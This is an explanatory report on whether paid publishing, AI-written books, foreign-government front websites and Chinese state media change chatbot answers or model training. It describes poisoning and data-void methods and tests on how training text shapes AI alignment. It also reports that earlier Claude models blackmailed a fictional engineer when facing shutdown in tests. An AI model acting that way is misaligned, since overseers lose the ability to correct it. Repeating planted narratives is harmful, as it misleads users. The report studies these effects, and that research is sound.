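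The topic was almost a perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's figures showed virtually no searches for it, so Germain had no competition and, until the story appeared, no audience. Other little-known sites may not get the same result. Liu and colleagues' WordPress site, for example, was not cited.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot continued to name Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because several pages now supported his claim, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to explain that it was false. If he is right, publicity about a hoax can sometimes strengthen it, although publicity about the Apollo-9 led to a correction.

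The first publisher to fill a data void has an advantage, because later ones have to compete with the pages already there. If a vendor guarantees a top-three place to more than three clients who sell the same thing, it can't keep that promise to all of them. Li, the founder of the company behind the Liqing software, told CCTV that his clients "all hope others won't engage in AI poisoning", even as they do it themselves.

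In an earlier test, described in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025), an employee of the search-optimisation company Ahrefs invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei and spread three false stories about it. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs' fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* reports that eight AI services answered 56 questions about the company, and nearly all of them used the stories, even though Xarumei's own website explicitly denied them. Makosiewicz concluded that chatbots favour the most detailed story.

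Search Engine Journal objected that a company with no history has no authority, so the chatbots had no reason to trust its official site over the others. It also questioned Claude's perfect score for scepticism, because Claude had not visited the Xarumei site and had little to be sceptical about. Both objections are reasonable. The test suggests what could happen to a new business that publishes little about itself, but it is weak evidence about an established brand.

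Seer Interactive's *GEO Experiment* does concern an established business, the marketing agency that wrote it. AI answers repeatedly stated that Seer had high turnover among its account managers. The agency traced the claim to one 2018 client review that several directories had copied. Seer believes the chatbots treated the copies as separate sources that agreed. If so, syndicated copies of a press release may also make chatbots more likely to repeat its claims.

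Seer responded by publishing its own staff-retention figure, 79.2%. Perplexity cited it the same day, but the citations had disappeared by February, after Perplexity changed the sources it used. Republishing the figure helped, though Seer concluded that a single blog post would not be a lasting fix. Seer sells this kind of work and describes only its own case, but its account is more credible because the result was unflattering to the agency.

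### Sellers' claims against the evidence

The highest share for press releases in either firm's counts was about 6%, so PR Newswire's description of them as "heavily cited" is wrong for chatbot answers in general. It may be right for questions about a particular company's announcements. Edelsburg's claim that nobody can pay to influence language models is also too strong as a general rule, because the $14 purchase is a counterexample.

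The promise of results within seven working days is believable for a little-known product, because first citations in Liu and colleagues' tests often came sooner than that. According to China Media Project, one vendor guaranteed a place in the top three "on any AI platform". That guarantee is not believable, because DeepSeek cited none of the articles in Liu and colleagues' main test and Claude did not repeat Germain's ranking. A vendor that chooses the question could also meet the guarantee without bringing in any customers, for example by getting a boiler maker ranked first for a narrow question such as "boiler brands for small bakeries in Qingdao".

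The promise that 80% to 90% of investors will see a tailored account seems exaggerated if it means that the vendor's articles determine the answer. Doubao had the highest rate in Liu and colleagues' main test, including a planted detail in 66% of its answers about an invented subject after it first cited one of the articles. A listed company's results also attract news reports and analysts' comments, which would compete with the vendor's version. The promise might still be true but nearly worthless, because a chatbot asked about earnings will often consult the company's own announcement, and a vendor could count every answer that repeats the company's message as a success.

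Some sellers also suggest that releases have a lasting effect because models are trained on them. The Toronto Stock Exchange says on a page for listed companies that each clear, factual release becomes part of a model's "long-term memory". Llama can recite CGTN's press release, which shows that models can memorize releases, but neither the exchange nor a wire service can make a model memorize a particular one.

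None of the offers described here guarantees that anyone will ask a chatbot the relevant question, that the chatbot will keep giving the desired answer after the client stops paying, or that it will repeat the claim when a user asks a sceptical question. The seller controls only the publishing, and chatbot companies can change which sources their chatbots use at any time. Between December 2025 and May 2026, press releases lost about four-fifths of their share in Muck Rack's counts, mostly because of ChatGPT. Despite this drop, a company that had paid in December for a year of releases in the hope of AI citations would still have received every copy the wire had promised.

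## Can bulk-published books change a model?

There appears to be no documented case of bulk-published books changing a deployed model's answers, so books have the least evidence of the three channels. Llama reproduced CGTN's press release, which shows that a paid announcement can reach a model's weights, and Liu and colleagues changed a chatbot's answer with a $14 purchase. Nobody seems to have shown either effect for a mass-produced book. Researchers have found, however, that stories and articles about AI can change a model's behaviour when added directly to its training data.

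### How books enter training data

Some developers have taken books from shadow libraries, websites that share copyrighted works without permission. In 2020 the programmer Shawn Presser turned the contents of one such site into Books3, a dataset of about 197,000 books, and Meta trained its first Llama model on it. Court records show that Meta and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, later downloaded books from LibGen, a much larger shadow library. Books are usually in these libraries because somebody chose to upload them, so a popular self-published novel could well be included, but a new title with no readers probably won't be. The source has also become expensive, with Anthropic agreeing in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated copies.

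Anthropic also bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. A new Kindle title is very unlikely to reach a model this way. Many Kindle titles have no printed edition, and Amazon prints self-published paperbacks only when someone orders one.

Licensing also favours established publishers. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a title to let an AI company train on selected non-fiction from the publisher's existing catalogue. A self-published author would have to find a buyer alone or through a licensing marketplace. A developer also has little reason to pay for an AI-written book when its own model could write one.

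A new title is most likely to reach a model if its author gives the full text away, because it can then be included in an open dataset. Free self-published titles reached early models through BookCorpus, and anyone can now upload a collection to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, though a developer still has to choose that dataset. Some open datasets exclude new books. Harvard's library released nearly a million scanned volumes in 2025, but only works old enough to be out of copyright.

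### The supply of AI-written books

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that monthly releases of English-language ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through an AI detector made by Pangram Labs. The share with AI-written text was close to zero until the end of 2022, then reached 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

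Few people read most of these books. Those with AI text had an average of 5.9 customer ratings, compared with 81.9 for the others, partly because the human-written books were older on average and had more time to collect ratings. After adjusting for age and subject, Reimers and Waldfogel still found that the AI books had about 61% fewer ratings.

The surge does not show up in US copyright registrations or in the number of ISBNs, the standard identifiers that publishers buy for their books. A developer who built a collection from ISBN records or publishers' catalogues would therefore miss much of it. Growth was fastest in non-fiction, where monthly travel releases rose about ninefold between 2022 and 2025. If a developer included Kindle books in bulk, AI-written guides could make up much of the text on a little-known destination.

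*AI-Assisted Writing*, which Krass wrote for an MIT research group, gives a lower figure from a study of 14,419 self-published genre novels. Books with more than a quarter of their text written by AI made up 20% of the sample and 12% of unit sales. The researchers studied only fiction and set a higher threshold for AI text, which probably explains much of the difference from Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate. Most such books find few readers, but the researchers found exceptions, including one that sold over 80,000 copies in a year.

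Some AI-written books have reached Google Books, Google's searchable collection. A 404 Media reporter searched it for "As of my last knowledge update", a stock phrase from ChatGPT's answers, and found dozens of books containing it (*Google Books Is Indexing AI-Generated Garbage*). Some were about chatbots and quoted the phrase deliberately, but most of those in the first eight pages of results were about other subjects and appeared to be AI-generated. Their presence in Google Books is not evidence that Google trained a model on them.

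### The Hyperstition project

Most people who publish AI-written books presumably want sales, but Aaron Silverbook wanted to influence future models. His project, Hyperstition, takes its name from a term for fiction that helps to make itself true. It starts from the worry that stories about treacherous AI teach real systems to be treacherous. His funding proposal, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, suggested diluting those stories with ones about helpful AI.

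Silverbook guessed that training sets contain about a billion words of fiction about AI. In roughly 700 million of them the AI misbehaves, which leaves 300 million words of stories about good AI. He put the cost of generating a 100,000-word book at a few dollars, and of doubling the good stories at about $7,000. The arithmetic is sound:

300,000,000 words ÷ 100,000 words per book = 3,000 books

$7,000 ÷ 3,000 books ≈ $2.33 per book

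Doubling the good stories would still leave them outnumbered, 600 million words to 700 million. Parity would take 4,000 books, which would cost about $9,300. Silverbook offered the starting figures as guesses, so they are much less certain than the arithmetic.

The project received $5,000 from ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, and produced 5,000 novels. Most retell existing plots with a kind AI added, such as a loyal AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. For about 2,000 of the books, Silverbook had chatbots summarise popular out-of-copyright fiction, and for the other 3,000 he took plots from WikiPlots, a collection of plot summaries. He borrowed plots because the models were bad at inventing them and at stopping at the right point. The prose was also poor, and when Silverbook released the first 500 novels, he wrote that they "still kinda suck" to human readers.

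The finished corpus contains about 880 million tokens, or roughly 660 million words. Silverbook estimates that it would more than triple the amount of fiction about good AI. But he released the novels as a file on Hugging Face, and an ordinary web crawl is unlikely to extract them. Publishing 5,000 books on Kindle would have taken one account almost ten years, because Amazon's limit, according to Krass, is ten new books a week.

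A common objection is that no outsider can write enough to matter. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario in which AI turns against people, has responded to the charge that such scenarios are themselves harmful. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group calls anything it writes "a drop in the ocean" and adds that developers could filter out harmful stories if they proved to be a problem. Five thousand novels would add more text, but developers could filter those out too. A developer who thinks kind stories help can also generate its own instead of waiting for others to publish them.

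Silverbook did not oversell the idea. As he began work on a second corpus, he wrote, "I don't really expect this to work".

### Controlled tests of writing about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the theory behind the project in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, and only the material about AI differed. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out nearly all discussion of AI, which removed 9.3% of the main pretraining data, or about 46 billion tokens. Given that volume, fiction is probably a small part of the text about AI that models are trained on.

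Two other models were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One set of documents showed AI systems behaving well when facing high-stakes choices, and the other showed them behaving badly. The documents included news articles, research papers and passages of science fiction.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Choosing the AI's own goals counts as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the last column, the researchers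 also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Base model, article scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | After instruction tuning, article scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

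The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which lasted through instruction tuning and extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect on the base model and none on the textbook scenarios. After tuning, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

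Timing changed this result. When the researchers added bad documents only near the end of base training, the misaligned share rose to between 67% and 74%, and was still about 42% after tuning. These late documents totaled 500 million tokens, a tenth of the amount spread through the main pretraining stage. Good documents added late also worked, but after tuning they did no better than those added throughout.

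The experiment was limited to small models, trained only one for each condition, and tested them on picking one of two answers, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The doses were also far larger than what Hyperstition produced. One per cent of Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would be 150 billion, or more than a million novels of 100,000 words. Those novels would cost about $2.6 million at Silverbook's price, and all of them would have to get past the developer's filters.

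### Hyperstition's stories in the same test

For the second corpus, Silverbook used an idea from the researcher Alex Turner. Models have already been trained on many stories about bad AI, so the new stories would describe an invented, angelic being with no reputation to overcome. A user could then tell the model that it was one of these beings. *Special Persona Training*, Silverbook's report on the work, describes 40,000 stories of about 10,000 words each, in settings from ancient Egypt to the Great Depression. Each story illustrates three principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

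Tice and colleagues worked with Silverbook and tested material from both corpora. They added it during midtraining, the last stage of base training, where it made up 1–2% of the data. Neither set of stories had nearly as much effect as the synthetic documents in the main experiment, and the researchers describe the fiction results as negative.

Silverbook called the outcome "mildly positive" because the story-trained model, when told that it was one of the angelic beings, made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. This is weak evidence that the stories helped, because the story-trained model had also learned from data without discussion of AI, and removing that discussion had already cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%.

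One likely reason for the difference is that novels spend most of their words on plot and scenery, while the synthetic documents were almost entirely about an AI's decisions. Those documents also closely resembled the test scenarios, which may have given them an unfair advantage. Silverbook became more pessimistic about fiction as a method. He suspects the stories are too repetitive for people to enjoy but not repetitive enough to train a model well.

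### Tests on commercial models

OpenAI researchers tried the approach on a model similar to the company's o4-mini in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, and another on the same number about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this step. All three were then trained to reason, without any safety training.

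On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two models trained on documents behaved about equally well, and on average slightly better than the third. In tests where the models acted as agents, such as coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, the three averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents of either kind may simply have made the subject more prominent. They used about 340 million tokens and note that this may have been too few.

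Anthropic had more success with stories. Its earlier models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer in tests when they faced shutdown. For *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves admirably. Adding about 12,000 stories to the constitution documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

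Unlike Hyperstition's novels, these stories described the AI character's reasons and inner state, and many showed it handling ordinary difficult conversations. The models were also more capable. These differences may matter, but Kutasov and colleagues do not know which features of the stories are necessary, and they got good results from other material too. In a separate experiment, 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant gave ethical advice worked as well as a far larger set of examples modelled on the tests.

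Anthropic has applied the techniques in this work to every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5, so synthetic fiction may well have affected deployed models. However, the company generated the stories and added them to the training data itself, rather than collecting them from a bookshop or a web crawl.

The company has also blamed the original blackmail on online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival (The Next Web, 2026). If that is right, decades of ordinary science fiction have influenced a commercial model without anyone intending it. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. In one test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests it was relying on general expectations about AI. The success of the kind stories also fits, but they might have helped whatever the cause was.

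### Human characters and the timing of training

Stories without any AI in them can also affect an assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the helpful character responded to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of the conversations with insults.

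Those 100 stories contain no more text than a single novel, but the model was fine-tuned only on stories after its main training, and it learned to write them in reply to users' requests. A novel in a pretraining corpus would make up a far smaller share of the text. *Story Imprinting* also reports that the assistant was more likely to copy characters who resembled it, such as helpful and polite ones, so a book's influence might depend on how much its characters resemble the assistant as well as on what they do.

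Researchers disagree about when such material works best. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from adding it late, whereas Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a clear advantage in adding it early. They inserted short first-person comments expressing an assistant's values into about 10% of pretraining documents. Models with 3 billion parameters made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas when trained on the comments from the start, but did not improve when trained on them only in midtraining. The two methods differ too much for either result to settle the question.

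The effect of the early comments also depended on later training. Minder and colleagues used instruction tuning to connect the assistant with the character they had created, and the benefits shrank when the tuning data did not match that character. Someone who publishes novels cannot influence a developer's instruction tuning, so even a book that was kept in the corpus might shape a character that is never connected to the finished assistant.

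## Has paid or state-backed publishing changed answers on political disputes?

State-backed publishing has probably changed answers in at least one case, that of China. Training a model on news that China's government scripted makes the model more favourable to that government, and commercial chatbots behave as if they had learned from similar text. The evidence is weaker for Russia's Pravda network and for a group of websites that Israel's government pays an American firm, Clock Tower X, to run. Chatbots have cited both, but a citation does not show that the answer would have been different without it.

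Russia and China publish through outlets they control or support, and Israel pays contractors to set up new sites. None of these campaigns relies mainly on press-release wires, but the campaigns are still a useful guide to what paid text can do because they have far more money than most buyers of press releases.

| Campaign | Text in training data | Text cited in answers | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
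| Pravda network (Russia) | In Common Crawl; use by developers unconfirmed | Yes, on narrow questions | Not shown |
| Clock Tower X sites (Israel) | In Common Crawl; use by developers unconfirmed | Yes in one investigation, no in two others | Not shown |
| Hanover Institute (Israel) | Unknown | Reports conflict | Not shown |
| State-coordinated news (China) | In an open corpus, with signs of it in commercial models | Not tested | Shown in an experiment on a small model, with indirect signs in commercial ones |

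### The Pravda audits

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in about 33% of their answers. It concluded that the network was grooming language models. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a similar audit a few weeks later and found 5% (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
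|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-2) |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 prompts, each put to each chatbot eight times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that supported the false claim | 33% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two audits found fairly similar rates of links to Pravda. They differ mainly in how often chatbots endorsed the claims, and the wording of the prompts probably explains much of that difference. NewsGuard presented each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. If the chatbots had complied with every request to spread a claim and never repeated one otherwise, the total would have been 33%.

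Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get round safety filters. This is a fair complaint if the figure is meant to describe what ordinary users see, but it matters less if the aim is to find out how a chatbot fails when prompted this way.

The obscurity of the claims explains less of the gap. Five of the 13 prompts in the second audit came from NewsGuard's own report, and another five matched very specific claims that appeared only on Pravda sites. Only the other three covered well-known claims that major news outlets had already debunked.

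A different set of chatbots could also easily have produced a higher or lower average, because Gemini alone gave 14 of the audit's 21 answers that supported the false claim. Those 14 were 13.5% of Gemini's answers. The 416 answers in the audit came from only 52 combinations of a prompt and a chatbot, so they are better evidence of how consistent each chatbot was than of how it would handle other claims. Gemini's verdict differed between repetitions of the same prompt 17% of the time, compared with 3–4% for the other three chatbots.

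The scoring is harder to compare. Alyukov and colleagues marked each answer by hand as supporting the claim or not. They say NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The last criticism may be overstated, because NewsGuard reported a separate category for debunking, which contained 48% of its answers. But without the scoring rules, outsiders cannot check how it distinguished debunking a claim from repeating it.

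The audits also support different explanations. In the second audit, all 34 answers that linked to Pravda were replies to the ten narrow prompts. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced such links on all kinds of subjects, so they attribute the links to data voids.

That test may be too strict. A network that publishes on everything will be most visible where few others have written, so flooding the web could produce this pattern. They reply that Pravda's sites mass-translate whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish and do not seem to target neglected subjects. The disagreement is then partly about the network's intentions, which cannot be inferred from chatbot answers. Users who ask about a neglected subject will get the same links either way.

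Four of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda used it to support the false claim. Of the other 30, about two thirds included a warning that the claim was unverified or connected it to disinformation, and the rest presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one answer identified the Pravda site itself as a source of disinformation.

Seventeen of the 21 false answers had no Pravda link, and nearly all the links came from Copilot, not Gemini. Data voids may explain the citations but not most of the errors. The chatbots could have made up the false answers, used pages they did not cite, or learned the claims in training. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots made them up, because several gave the same false answer to the same prompt. Distinguishing between the other two explanations would require repeating the questions with web search turned off. DFRLab's audit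 could not settle this, because most of Pravda's articles were newer than the model it tested.

### Clock Tower X's contract

Clock Tower X belongs to Brad Parscale, who managed most of Donald Trump's 2020 presidential campaign. In September 2025 the firm registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a US law that requires people who do political work for a foreign government to disclose it. The firm's client is Havas Media, an advertising group that works for Israel's government, and the stated purpose of the work is a nationwide US campaign against antisemitism.

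The clause that drew attention, quoted in Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that opposes much of American military policy abroad, commits the firm to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The aim is evidently to influence how chatbots frame their answers. The firm also agreed to use software from Market Brew, a company that models how search engines rank pages, to raise the visibility of "relevant narratives".

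The rest of the contract is mostly conventional advertising. *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) reports that the firm had to produce at least 100 pieces of content and 5,000 variants each month, with 80% tailored to young people on platforms such as TikTok and Instagram. It also had to deliver 50 million paid views a month.

Havas agreed to pay $1.5 million a month for four months, or $6 million. Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, found a December 2025 filing that put the value at $9 million. In June 2026 Clock Tower X (2026) filed a schedule of seven further monthly payments of $4.5 million, covering April to October. The Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front*, a paper from the think tank behind Responsible Statecraft, gives the total as $46.5 million. That figure fits the filings if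 the three amounts are separate:

$6 million + $9 million + (7 × $4.5 million) = $46.5 million

Much of this money went to work unrelated to chatbots' answers. The Intercept (2026) reports that Parscale directed $6 million to SparkFire Technologies, which uses AI to hold text-message conversations with Americans. The Quincy Institute counts just under $5 million for a political strategist whose firm supplies most of the campaign's staff, and more than $500,000 for advertising through a subsidiary of Salem Media, a Christian broadcaster where Parscale is an executive. The June schedule labels every payment "Digital Advertising", and the filings don't list the websites' cost separately, so the websites cost at most $46.5 million and probably far less.

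### The websites and their purpose

By spring 2026 the firm had set up at least 11 websites, each with its own name and subject. Allyvia promotes the military alliance between the United States and Israel, Justorium defends the legality of Israel's conduct in Gaza, Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker, and Truth About Iran argues against Iran's government. A notice at the foot of each site names Clock Tower X and the State of Israel, though the sites look like those of independent organisations. In the summer of 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's index recorded new material from the firm every two or three days.

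The articles read like policy analysis. In February 2026, Clock Tower X filed one from Allyvia that presents a US-owned nuclear facility in Israel as consistent with Trump's preference for direct agreements between states. Few people seem to read these articles. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About Gaza* reports that most of the sites average a few hundred visitors a month.

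Market Brew helped design the sites. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes how the team built a simulated AI platform and checked which of the team's pages it selected. Pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure did best. Guerra and colleagues found no such benefit in data voids, but far more has been published about Gaza.

Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly. Stouffer said publishers can only make it more likely that the system retrieves their facts when somebody asks a question.

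Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the sites were meant to influence search engines and chatbots (*Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging*). He denied that this was a "foreign influence campaign", arguing that the firm discloses everything in its filings, that it corrects false claims from Iran, and that its facts match long-standing American policy. He called it "ethical and critical" to make sure AI systems contain accurate information.

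The disclosure makes this campaign much easier to study than Pravda, but it does not show whether the articles are accurate or whether someone who reads a chatbot's summary will learn who paid for them.

### Tests of whether chatbots cite the sites

Parscale's team told Axios in April 2026 that popular AI systems were already using the sites, but declined to provide data. Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in language taken from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner also failed to get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the sites.

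Drop Site News had more success in July, when it asked Perplexity, "Is it beneficial for the US to enhance military cooperation with Israel?" It reported that the chatbot answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its first source. Microsoft Copilot also cited Clock Tower X's sites.

These results are compatible, because the reporters tested different chatbots, with different questions, on different dates. Copilot also supplied nearly all the Pravda links in Alyukov and colleagues' audit and cited OtterlyAI's press releases more than any other service did. It may therefore be more likely than other chatbots to cite little-known pages in general.

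Drop Site also says in its headline that the campaign is "working", and disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis agreed. The Perplexity answer shows that a page paid for by a government can become the leading source on a disputed question, but not that the page produced the "Yes". The question's wording favored a "Yes", and many American officials and research institutes have made the same case for years. Liu and colleagues ruled out other sources by planting details that existed nowhere else. A better test of Allyvia's effect would be to ask Perplexity the question many times, with Allyvia available and with it blocked, and compare the answers.

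The evidence for an effect through training is weaker. Drop Site found pages from the sites in Common Crawl but conceded that they were "a drop in the bucket". It pointed to research in which a very small number of documents could manipulate a model regardless of the size of the corpus. That finding applies better to the hidden triggers studied by Souly and colleagues than to a few hundred articles on a subject as heavily covered as Gaza.

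The evidence also does not show that the campaign has changed anyone's opinions. For that to happen, a reader would have to ask a relevant question, receive an answer that the sites had altered, and be persuaded by it. Axios notes that 60% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel in a 2026 Pew survey, up from 53% a year earlier. That rise is weak evidence that the campaign failed, because the increase might have been larger without it, and the war in Gaza and the strikes on Iran would far outweigh any effect of a few websites.

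### The Hanover Institute

Israel's government has also paid for a smaller project of the same kind. The American advertising firm Piro runs the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which published more than 100 articles in its first month. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes the articles as AI-written. Some of their titles are questions that people might ask a chatbot, such as "Is there a starvation policy in Gaza?"

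Reports disagree about who found that chatbots use these articles. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, says a Politico investigation found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing them. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* attributes the finding to Piro's own tests. This matters because Piro was working on a $100,000 campaign and had an interest in showing results. When Novara, a left-wing British outlet, put similar questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, none used the institute as a source.

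### Chinese state media in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) provides the strongest evidence that political publishing can affect language models' answers through training. Five of its six studies concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, and counted a page as a match if it shared many five-word sequences with one of the articles.

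About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents, which is roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The match rate was much higher for political subjects, reaching almost 24% for one of the political keywords, while the rate for pages about football or the weather was close to the average.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so most of the wording had spread to other parts of the web. Duplicates had already been removed from CulturaX, but a page that copies a few paragraphs into a longer text is not a duplicate. A press release might therefore leave more text in a corpus through articles that borrow its sentences than through full copies on partner sites.

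The second study tested whether commercial models had memorised phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models were given the first half of 1,000 such phrases, each 20 words long, and asked to complete them. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. The models had probably trained on the wording, though the test does not show which site it came from.

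### The training experiment

In the third study, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen little Chinese text, and measured how it changed. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets with matching topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese pages from CulturaX. Each version then went through ordinary instruction tuning in English.

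The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China and compared its answers with those of the original model. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when the question was in Chinese, compared with about half the time if the extra training had made no difference. The other two kinds of text also made the model's answers more favourable, but by less.

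That figure measures how often the answers moved in China's favour, not how far they moved. In one example, the original model was asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy and answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it replied that "China is a democratic country". The version trained on unscripted state news denied that China was an autocracy but described a mixed system, and the version trained on random pages still called China autocratic.

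The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese. It also persisted after instruction tuning, unlike most of the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' largest model. The English tuning data may have changed little of what the model had learned in Chinese.

The number of articles is close to what Slocum and colleagues needed to implant a false claim. Like their result, this one may not apply to a model trained from scratch, because the text was added after the main training. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1, but say they cannot tell how closely the experiment resembles the way companies train their models.

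### The audits of commercial chatbots

Researchers outside the companies cannot retrain a commercial model without Chinese state media, so the next studies looked for the effect that state media would be likely to have on answers. A model draws more on Chinese text when the question is in Chinese. If that text includes a lot of state media, answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

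The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers into one language, and asked nine assistants which answer in each pair was more favourable to the government. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time.

A language model then judged answers from more systems. It chose the Chinese version in 68.8% of cases for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, so the larger model from each company had the larger gap. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. The fifth study found the same gap with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

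In the last study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Finland. They asked about each country's government in that language and in English. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable than those in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly less so.

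The six studies support different kinds of conclusion, and only one directly tests the effect of state media on a model.

| Study | Kind of evidence | What could weaken the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text in CulturaX | Direct observation of a corpus | Companies may filter their data differently |
| Completion of phrases | Indirect sign of training | The wording may have come from pages outside state media |
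| Extra training of Llama | Controlled experiment; causal for this model | The text came last, in a model with little other Chinese |
| Chinese and English questions | Causal for the language of the question, but not for state media | Other Chinese writing may also be more favourable |
| Questions from real users | The same | The same |
| Comparison of 37 countries | Correlation | Countries with little press freedom differ in many other ways |

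The table's fourth row is the main weak point. A model might answer more warmly in Chinese because ordinary Chinese writers are more positive about their country, whatever the state publishes. The Llama experiment supports the state-media explanation, because scripted news had a stronger effect than random Chinese pages or unscripted news on the same events. The 37-country comparison also supports it, since national pride alone would not obviously vary with press freedom. State media is therefore a good explanation for the results as a whole, but its share of the effect in any commercial model is unknown.

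### Newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024. For the paper's companion website, the team used current models to repeat the memorisation tests, the two-language questions and the country comparison. Messing, one of the authors, reports that the main findings held. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Every current model was still more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

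The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases. Larger models generally memorise more, so this does not necessarily mean that their training data contains a larger share of state media. The same researchers ran the replication using the same design, so it shows that the pattern has lasted but does not establish its cause.

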